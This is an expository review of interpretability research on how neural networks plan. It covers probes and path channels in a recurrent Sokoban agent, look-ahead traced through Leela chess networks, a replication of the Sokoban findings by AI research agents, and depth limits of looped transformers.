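### Making the agent take the longer route

A probe contains a list of 32 weights for each answer. Adding that list to the network's memory at a square should push the memory towards that answer:

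g′ = g + w

Here g is the memory at the square and w is the probe's list for, say, "up". If the arrows are part of a plan, changing them should change what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues tested this on two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route. In the other, it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and a vector for a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those from adding random vectors of similar size.

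| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 (final) | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The final-layer results for the box's route are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. For the agent's route, random vectors gave very uneven results, with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points across five sets. Some sets evidently worked quite well, perhaps because any large disturbance along the short path makes the agent less likely to take it.

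The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. The decoded plans confirm this. Four steps into a level, they showed the new route instead of the old one. This is evidence for the second of the three claims, that the network computes over its representation of the future, because a network that only read stored arrows would have had nothing to follow after the first square.

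A similar change could replace thinking time. The agent solved none of 200 further corridor levels without thinking steps, but most with them. When the researchers added an arrow at the corridor entrance to mark that the agent would walk in, it solved many of the levels without thinking steps. This arrow worked well in the second layer. An arrow marking that the nearer box would move aside did no better than a random vector in the second layer, but it worked in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes in the second layer, or between the second and third, and then updates the box routes in the third.

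They also tracked how the plan developed over the first 50 million steps of training, using a copy of the network saved every million steps. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate probes gained more from thinking time, and so did copies whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks. These correlations are weak evidence, since almost everything about an agent improves early in training. Still, the test could have ruled out the arrows as an explanation for the gain if the gain had appeared well before they did.

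### A path through the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues extended the analysis from the activations to the weights. They studied the DRC(3,3) from their earlier work, which is a different trained network from the one Bush and colleagues probed. They found that they could read its plan without probes. In 20 of the network's 96 channels, or grids of activations, a high activation on a square means that a box there will be pushed in one particular direction. Another 10 channels represent the agent's moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 channels the path channels.

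Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right. In an idealised network with one channel for each direction, the finished plan looks like this, with `$` for the box, `.` for the target and `-` for no activation:

```
board      down       right
$          1 - -      - - -
           1 - -      - - -
    .      - - -      1 1 -
```

The box moves down from the first two squares of the left-hand column and right from the first two squares of the bottom row.

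The network builds this from both ends. Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on "down" at the box and "right" at the square just before the target:

```
           down       right
           1 - -      - - -
           - - -      - - -
           - - -      - 1 -
```

The path extension kernels then extend the path from both ends. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies at every square. One kernel activates "down" at each square where "down" is active one square above, because a box pushed down from the square above would land there. This extends the path forward from the box. A second kernel extends the path backward from the target by activating "right" at each square where "right" is active one square further right. After one round of each, the two halves meet in the bottom left-hand corner and the plan is complete.

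Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative activation, which keeps a path from running into a wall or past its goal.

If the floor is open, the box could equally well go right first and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level like this, and both routes were visible after the first tick. The kernels that connect different directions are mostly negative, so each direction suppresses the others on the same square while reinforcing itself. Suppose, for illustration, that on every tick each direction's activation is multiplied by 1.5 and reduced by the other's, with negative results set to zero. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.4 and 0.15 after one tick, then 0.45 and 0 after the next,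 so a small lead is enough to eliminate the alternative. In the real network, "down" won within two steps because its weights reinforce it slightly more strongly. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

The extension kernels also remove bad paths. They copy negative activation along a path as well as positive activation. When a path hits a wall, the negative value at the wall therefore spreads back and erases the last few squares. In one 20-by-20 level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative activation spread back towards the junction and weakened the path there until the other branch took over and connected with the path from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive, the network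 planned a route straight through it.

They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for channels that hold imminent ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because the channels for imminent moves also turn negative when one direction suppresses another.

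The network represents imminent and distant moves separately, which gives the plan some order in time. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a single arrow cannot represent both pushes. The network therefore keeps the later push in a long-term channel, which covers moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the agent has made the first push.

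To turn the plan into an action, the network copies the box's path into the agent's channels, shifted by one square. To push a box down, for example, the agent has to start from the square above it. The agent's channels also extend paths from the agent to the box. Four other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the board, which the final layers use to choose the action. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

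### Tests of the mechanism

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should lower the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium-difficulty levels. At each step, they deleted what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the channels recompute their activations from the previous observation.

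| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

The third row controls for the difference in size between the first two groups. With equal numbers of channels, the path channels were still about four times as important. The agent still solved some levels with no memory in any path channel, but this test cannot show whether it formed a new short plan at each step or used heuristics.

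In another test, the researchers edited activations to make the agent make a different next move. Editing the box channels worked 86% of the time, slightly more often than editing along the directions found by probes (82.5%). For the agent's own moves, editing channels worked 53% of the time and editing along probe directions worked 21% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

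Their account also suggested a fix for a failure on a 40-by-40 level. The original network could not extend a path there beyond about 10 to 15 squares, because the activations faded with distance. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where stronger kernels were unnecessary. Scaling up all the kernels that update and maintain the plan let the agent solve the level. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop with 1.4. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so the identified paths are probably not the only thing that has to persist on a large board.

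### How close this comes to search

Both teams say the process resembles bidirectional search. In the textbook version, a program explores states forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches reach the same state. The Sokoban network also works from both ends, but it joins route segments for individual boxes, and nobody has found whole board states in its channels.

The routes for all the boxes fit on the same few grids, so the network can extend them at the same time. It also detects some conflicts between them, such as two boxes with routes to the same target.

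The network keeps no list of rejected plans. A route that loses the competition fades, and the network can return to it only by building it again. This might be one reason extra thinking time makes the agent fail a few levels it would otherwise solve.

The network's partial transition model covers where a pushed box goes and the rule that it cannot enter a wall. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the research by its first author, describes the memory as "not a true world model" because it does not approximate the game's full dynamics, but argues that it does enough to play the role of one.

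The evidence is strong that the network forms plans and acts on them, but weakest that it evaluates them, the remaining part of Bush and colleagues' definition. The network drops blocked routes and keeps stronger ones, but it does not seem to compare their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level in which a box could take a route of 7 squares or one of 13. When they started the network with both routes two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they tend to connect first.

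Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the path activations as a kind of value function, because they carry positive and negative signals along a route. They go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The mechanism they describe does not depend on this label. One could equally say that training produced a procedure for connecting boxes to targets, and that the goal exists only in the procedure's design.

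Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 channels uninterpreted, and they also cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason, which suggests that heuristics still influence the choice.

### Other networks and other games

The detailed analysis covers a single network, but Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more that they had trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and most showed a clear pattern of directions suppressing one another. The method is imperfect, matching the researchers' own labels for the main network's path channels with an F1 score of about 0.74. All five networks have the same design and learned the same game, so the agreement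 shows that this design reliably learns this solution but provides little evidence about other designs.

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* reports probe results for a 24-layer ResNet, which has no memory and runs each layer once. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's moves up to about layer 16. This order fits the idea that the network plans the box routes first. The improvement across layers also suggests that successive layers can serve the same purpose as successive ticks. The summary of the paper reports no analysis of the ResNet's weights, so it is unclear whether its layers extend paths as the DRC's kernels do.

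The results from Mini Pacman, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts, are less clear. Probes detected little of the representation of the agent's moves that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, the author found a related representation that a 3-by-3 probe could decode. The decoded plan seemed to grow forward from the agent to varying depths. The agent may have learned a different method because the game has no fixed pairs of boxes and targets to connect. The author presents these results as preliminary, and trying several representations until one works makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

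With enough ticks, probes could decode plans for mazes as large as 199 by 199 from a DRC trained on mazes from 5 by 5 to 25 by 25. This is good evidence that the network learned a general procedure, because it could not have memorised routes of that length. But mazes are much easier than Sokoban for this kind of network, since only the agent's position changes in a maze.

### A repeat of the analysis by AI agents

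Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could make the same discoveries independently. They used Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and share papers. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or the original paper. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' findings into 11 items.

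Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 findings, or 76%. It recovered nearly all of the findings about probes, 64% of those about how plans form and change, and 60% of those about interventions. It did not recover the finding about bidirectional search. Two other AI research systems, with at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings.

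This is a useful check on the probing results, because the agents had to support each finding with their own experiments. It is not a fully independent replication, since the agents were given a network and did not train new ones, and Chung co-wrote both papers. Some of the AI models may also have been trained on the original paper, which came out before the latest of their knowledge cutoffs. Du and Chung argue that this cannot explain the whole result, because the models recovered few of the findings when prompted directly.

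The study's failure to recover bidirectional search is weak evidence against it. Taufeeque and colleagues found forward and backward kernels in the weights of five networks, but the checklist did not cover those kernels or the path channels, so the study did not test that part of the account.

The agents also did not clearly extend the original work. They made 24 research proposals that went beyond its findings, but one of the original paper's authors scored three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

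## Look-ahead in a single pass of a chess network

The Sokoban network repeats its layers and carries its memory from one move to the next, but most chess networks run each layer once on a position, output a move, and keep no memory between moves. Any look-ahead therefore has to be finished by the last layer.

### Playing strength without tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could replace search in chess. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers, networks in which each part of the input can draw information from every other part, to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million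 weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from positions in its training data.

Grandmasters have ratings like that, but the same network reached only 2,299 against other programs on the site. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master", because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls. The network also had some help from search. In easily won positions it rated many moves as near-certain wins, and it could switch between them without ever finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed it, played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

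The network needed about 30 passes to choose each move, one for every legal move, because its input was a position together with one candidate move. It never received the position that would follow, so this is not explicit planning. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output the best move directly. These solved 65.7% of puzzles in a single pass, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that scored every move. Most of that difference seems to come from the training data, since a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 examples for learning to score moves but only one for learning to output the best move.

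A cleaner comparison uses one network in two ways. Leela's network outputs a policy and a value. It can play the policy's most probable move after one pass, or a program can make each legal move, run the network on each resulting position and pick the move with the best value. The second method is one step of explicit search, although it is often called "searchless" too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both methods for Leela's newer 191-million-weight network. Ruoss and colleagues had already measured both for an older Leela network, T82, and also tested it with tree search.

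| How the network chooses a move | T82: Elo | T82: puzzles solved | Chessformer: Elo | Chessformer: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move after one pass | 2,292 | 88.6% | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| Best value among the positions one move ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% | 2,466 | 97.2% |
| Tree search with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | not tested | not tested |

The ratings come from separate tournaments between programs and don't correspond to human ratings. For Chessformer, one step of search added 92 Elo points, which means an expected score of about 63% against the single-pass version. The search took about 20 times as much computation, 152 billion operations per move instead of 7.6 billion. In a single pass, Chessformer had a higher rating than the 270-million-weight network of Ruoss and colleagues, which used 427 billion operations per move.

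Miłosz and colleagues asked whether a single pass could do better if the network were no longer trained to imitate search. Leela's policy learns to reproduce how a search divides its computation among moves, which doesn't quite match the goal of choosing the best move for a player that cannot search. Its training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker player would reach different ones. They therefore had Chessformer play against itself using single passes, and adjusted it according to whether each move improved its estimated result. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising.

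After about 2,000 training steps, the gains were small. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the highest-rated version gained about 17 Elo points (±8). That version was the best of many, so its Elo gain is probably a little overstated. A control network trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them but lost about 258 Elo points. A network can evidently improve at puzzles while playing worse chess, yet most research on look-ahead in chess networks relies on puzzles.

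### Unfamiliar starting positions

Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces and otherwise keeps the rules of chess almost unchanged. The shuffle makes memorised openings useless and leads to unfamiliar positions later, so Chess960 tests how much a network depends on having seen similar positions.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of about 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass. They entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. It was 115 Elo points ahead of one of these opponents, Stockfish at level 2, in ordinary chess, but 124 behind it in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves of each Chess960 game for both sides, so the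 drop was not confined to the opening.

The network had similar Lichess ratings in ordinary chess (1,550) and Chess960 (1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and remembered openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start. Lichess also rates the two games separately, so similar ratings don't necessarily mean similar strength.

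The network made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960, so its ability to follow the rules carried over better than its ability to choose good moves. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop inside the network of Ruoss and colleagues. Probes trained on ordinary positions recognised a well-placed knight 83.6% of the time in ordinary chess and 72.4% of the time in Chess960. Part of that drop may come from the probes rather than the network.

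None of this rules out look-ahead. A network could follow a line of moves correctly and then misevaluate the unfamiliar position at the end. A tree search that used the same network to evaluate positions would have that problem too.

### Where Leela's policy comes from

The best evidence of look-ahead in chess networks comes from T82, a network that normally guides a tree search. Researchers have studied it without the search.

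Explicit search nevertheless shaped it. Like AlphaGo Zero's policy, its policy p learned to match the share of visits that each move received in a search. If N(a) is the number of visits to move a, then the target π and the loss that training reduces are

π(a) = N(a) / (total visits)

loss = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

If a search made 600 visits, 450 of them to a knight sacrifice, the policy's target for the sacrifice was 75%. The search might have found the sacrifice only by simulating the checkmate that follows. The network had to predict the result of those simulations from the position on the board, without receiving the simulations as input.

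Any look-ahead in Leela is therefore partly a product of explicit search, whereas the Sokoban agent learned from reward alone. But Leela's network cannot have copied the search step by step, because the search ran the network hundreds of times, one position after another, and a single pass has only 15 layers to reach a similar answer.

### Tracing a future move through the layers

Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in T82's activations. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's score from the final activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The researchers guessed that earlier layers might likewise represent future moves on the squares they involve.

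Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones T82 failed, since it might not represent the right line. About 22,500 remained. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. They count both sides' moves, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

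To test this, they altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece. They kept changes that strongly affected T82's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran T82 on the original position, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and ran the remaining layers. They measured how much this replacement, called activation patching, reduced the log-odds of the right move, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability.

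In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Two other squares were bound to matter somewhere in the network, the altered square because the two inputs differ there and the first move's target square because it directly affects the output. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's target in the middle layers, and the first move's target in the last layers.

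The network therefore has to move information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which a transformer does with attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information one square takes from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In one head in layer 12, the weight that controls how much the first move's target square takes from the third move's was the largest of all 4,096 in 29.8% of the puzzles.

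Jenner and colleagues set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so either the network has other routes for the same information or it does not always need it.

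Other heads seem to compute the effects of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked the heads that matched the piece making the third move. If it was a rook, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. This reduced the log-odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, all of which had lines longer than three moves. Blocking heads for a different piece had little effect.

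They also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It receives the activations h on the first move's target square t and scores every square y by

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t) + c

where U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The formula has the same form as the one the attention head uses to compute its weights. The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, and the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network managed 15%. Such a high figure is possible only because the puzzles have one best line and T82 finds its first move.

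For these puzzles, the probe is good evidence that the network represents a future move, and the interventions are good evidence that it uses that representation to choose the current move. The opponent's reply, the second move, seems to matter little, and the reason is less clear. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. But the reply's square was not important in the remaining puzzles, where the two squares differ. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be too obvious to need much computation.

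### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes on the trained network predicted the target squares of these moves better than probes on an untrained network, though accuracy on the seventh was low. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The head in layer 12 contributed to this effect too, apparently by carrying information back from the fifth move as well as the third.

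The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted the puzzles by whether successive moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures on the first move's target square and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the rook example. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The same layer 12 head also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in that layer mattered more in other lines. A general search procedure would not need separate parts for checkmates, so this looks more like a set of specialised routines. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

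To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as expected if its choice depends on what each move leads to. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. Two lines are also far fewer than the hundreds of positions in a tree search.

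Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined the same question without selecting for tactical puzzles. They used the newer Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned, and trained a second set of layers to break its activations into thousands of separate features. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "one of the player's own pawns is here". For the two most probable moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected each move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features in either set. When one move was clearly more probable than the other, this overlap fell to 1.6%.

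So the network handles its leading candidate moves largely separately and in parallel, as a player comparing them would have to. But a collection of heuristics could produce the same result, since one that favours a rook move and another that favours a bishop move would not need to share features. Lin and colleagues also found that features for one move had little effect on later features for the other. The two moves may therefore affect each other only at the output, where the network turns all the scores into probabilities.

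### How much this shows about planning

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the set Jenner and colleagues started with, and even in the full set, every position has one clearly winning move. Ordinary positions often have several reasonable moves and no forced line. T82 may handle most of them with heuristics, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also found weaker effects in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

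A learned heuristic could explain the rook example without look-ahead. A square from which a rook would threaten the king may already matter in the current position, and the network could have learned that a nearby sacrifice is promising when such a square exists. The choice of altered positions makes this less likely, because the weaker network hardly responded to the changes and so presumably had no heuristic that depended on them. But T82 is larger and could have learned heuristics that the weaker network lacks. The heads that follow the third piece's moves from its future square are harder to explain with a heuristic, since they seem to process what the piece would do once it got there.

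Because the chess network makes only one pass per position, researchers cannot give it more internal computation and test whether its choice of move improves, which they did with the Sokoban agent. They can only compare positions that require more look-ahead with positions that require less. Miłosz and colleagues did this with forced checkmates. The network made a new pass at each turn, and they counted a puzzle as solved only if it found a winning move every time.

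| Checkmate in | Solved by the original network | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column corrects for longer puzzles needing more moves. After the right first move, a checkmate in five becomes a checkmate in four, so dividing 58.0% by 77.2% gives a first-move accuracy of about 75%. This assumes that the resulting positions are about as hard as the test's four-move puzzles. The corrected accuracy still falls steadily as the checkmate gets further away. A fixed amount of look-ahead would produce this pattern, but so would heuristics that are less reliable for more distant checkmates.

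### Solutions that the last layer overrides

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested what T82 would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations to the part of the network that selects moves. The Elo ratings of the resulting players rose from 351 with no layers to 993 after the sixth, barely changed for several layers, and then climbed from 1,117 to 2,268 over the last three.

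In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except that T82 had to fail the puzzle. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could clearly follow the winning line after the first move. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate. In 87.3% the right line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network ranked a quiet move first.

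Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found that look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 again reduced the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The researchers also examined the puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of these, the move no longer ranked first once they removed the same weight, which linked its lead to look-ahead.

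In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the final layer's attention heads had run, and overrode it only in the last set of units before the output.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that these late stages favour safe play. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure how the moves preferred at each layer would change king safety and threats. Earlier layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, and later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king. To test whether this shift caused the override, they added a fixed vector to the activations near the end of the network, which reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

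Lin and colleagues describe a case that supports the same conclusion. White could give checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the newer network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they switched off the feature that registers a white pawn near White's own king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They traced the mistake to too much weight on defence. Such failures are rare, as the same network misses only about six in 10,000 checkmates in one move.

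The steering result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most of these puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so almost any push towards aggression should solve more of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same vector also solved 34.4% of those in which the right move had never ranked first at any layer, so there was no lost solution to restore. In all, it solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. It did much better than random vectors, so a bias towards safe moves does seem to play a part, but some of the 71.7% probably comes from a general bias towards attacking moves.

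The late layers also account for much of the network's strength. The last layer alone raises the Elo rating from 1,670 to 2,268, so removing it to recover the discarded puzzle solutions would make the network weaker overall. Its bias toward safe moves presumably helps in most games but leads to mistakes in the unusual positions that puzzle collectors look for.

The training target favored the right move in forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to create its training data, the search gave that move an average of 93.1% of its visits. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, so the network applied a habit it had learned from ordinary games.

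### What one step of explicit search would add

T82 also estimates who will win, and this estimate is often better than its choice of move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it chose. A program that made both moves on a simulated board and compared the network's values for the resulting positions would therefore choose correctly in about 8,390 of the 8,648 puzzles.

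That overstates what one step of search would achieve in practice, because the program would not know which two moves to compare. If it tried every legal move, it might give some third move a higher value than the right one. The puzzles are also favourable cases, because Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which the network could find the rest of the line after the first move was played. The network probably would not often misjudge the position at that point.

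One step of search still helped greatly on puzzles in general. It cut T82's failure rate from 11.4% with a single pass to 4.1%, and Chessformer's from 6.5% to 2.8%. These figures include any puzzles where the extra step made the result worse.

Search helps partly because playing the first move on a simulated board brings the solution closer. In the rook example, the network has to look past a sacrifice and a capture to find the checkmate. After the knight sacrifice, only the capture and the checkmate remain, and the network can use all 15 layers again on this shorter problem. It also no longer has to choose the sacrifice, so a policy that favours quiet moves cannot rule it out. The network only has to evaluate the resulting position.

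Evaluating only the positions after the network's top two moves might keep much of the benefit while taking three passes in all, instead of 20 or more. Miłosz and colleagues found that when the newer network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. If its value estimates were as reliable as T82's in forgotten puzzles, comparing the two positions would correct about 69% of its failures. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two networks and ignores puzzles in which the comparison would replace a right move with a wrong one.

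One step of search helps much less in whole games than in puzzles. For T82, it closed about two-thirds of the gap in puzzle accuracy between a single pass and a 400-simulation tree search, but only 22% of the gap in Elo. Puzzles contain a decisive move, and the position after it is often easy to recognise as winning. In most other positions, the values after different moves are close together, and the program has to search further to tell them apart.

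A full tree search can also solve the forgotten puzzles, but the late override slows it down, because the search takes longer to find the right move when that move has a low prior. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela needed less search to solve these puzzles when it used the policy from the second-to-last layer. The last layer's policy worked better on puzzles that the network already solved.

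## What extra internal computation requires: depth, memory, training and stopping

One step of explicit search helps a chess network partly because it lets the network use all its layers again. A looped network also reuses its layers, but it runs them repeatedly on the same input without simulating a board. Whether this helps depends on the problem, how much information the network can carry from one repetition to the next, and how it was trained.

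### Depth

A layer computes all its activations at once from those of the previous layer. Independent calculations can share a layer, but a calculation that uses another's result must happen in a later layer.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups 1,000 times and a network has to work out where each cup ends up. Following the cups through each shuffle in turn takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A quicker method combines the shuffles in pairs. Shuffles 1 and 2 amount to a single rearrangement, as do shuffles 3 and 4, and the network can work out all 500 combinations at the same time. It then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one rearrangement is left. This takes 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps, because each round halves the number of rearrangements. Twice as many shuffles would need one more round, so even this method needs more depth as the sequence grows.

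Complexity theory suggests that the growth is unavoidable. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of simple gates (and, or, not, and majority vote) can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. Tracking the cups and deciding whether a path links two points in a graph (graph connectivity) are both outside TC⁰ if widely held conjectures are true.

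*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can do both if it repeats a block of layers about log₂ n times for inputs of size n. To find paths, the transformer first records which pairs of points have a direct link. Two points are at most two steps apart if some third point is at most one step from each, and at most four steps apart if some third point is at most two steps from each. Each round doubles the distance covered. The computation takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 30 layers for the 40 floor squares of a small Sokoban layout, and 38 for 1,000 squares.

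Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects. Transformers needed about 4.8 extra layers to double the length of sequence they could track with 95% accuracy. Doubling the width of a six-layer transformer increased that length by only about seven rearrangements. These figures come from the best training run at each size, so a typical run would do worse.

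Logarithmic looping has limits too. For example, it cannot compute the output of every logic circuit unless parallel computers can drastically speed up every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt.

Distance adds a further delay in a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, because each layer moves information only one square. Without global pooling, such as the whole-board shortcut in the recurrent Sokoban network, information needs N − 1 layers to travel between opposite corners of an N-by-N grid. That is 9 layers on a 10-by-10 board and 29 on a 30-by-30 board. If each update reaches only the four adjacent squares, the same trips take 18 and 58 layers.

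Those minimums assume a signal that can pass through walls. A network that traces a route along corridors needs one update per step of the route, or about half as many if it works from both ends. A 110-step route through a 30-by-30 maze therefore takes 110 updates, or 55 from both ends. The doubling method would need only seven rounds, but it stores a number for every pair of squares, 810,000 in all, while tracing stores only 900, one per square.

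### What Sokoban's complexity rules out

Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, a result about all possible levels on boards of every size. If a single looped network could solve every level in a number of loops that grew only polynomially with board size, computers could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, which almost no one expects. This obstacle disappears if the number of loops can grow exponentially, because problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory. A convolutional network's memory grows with the board, since it keeps activations for every square.

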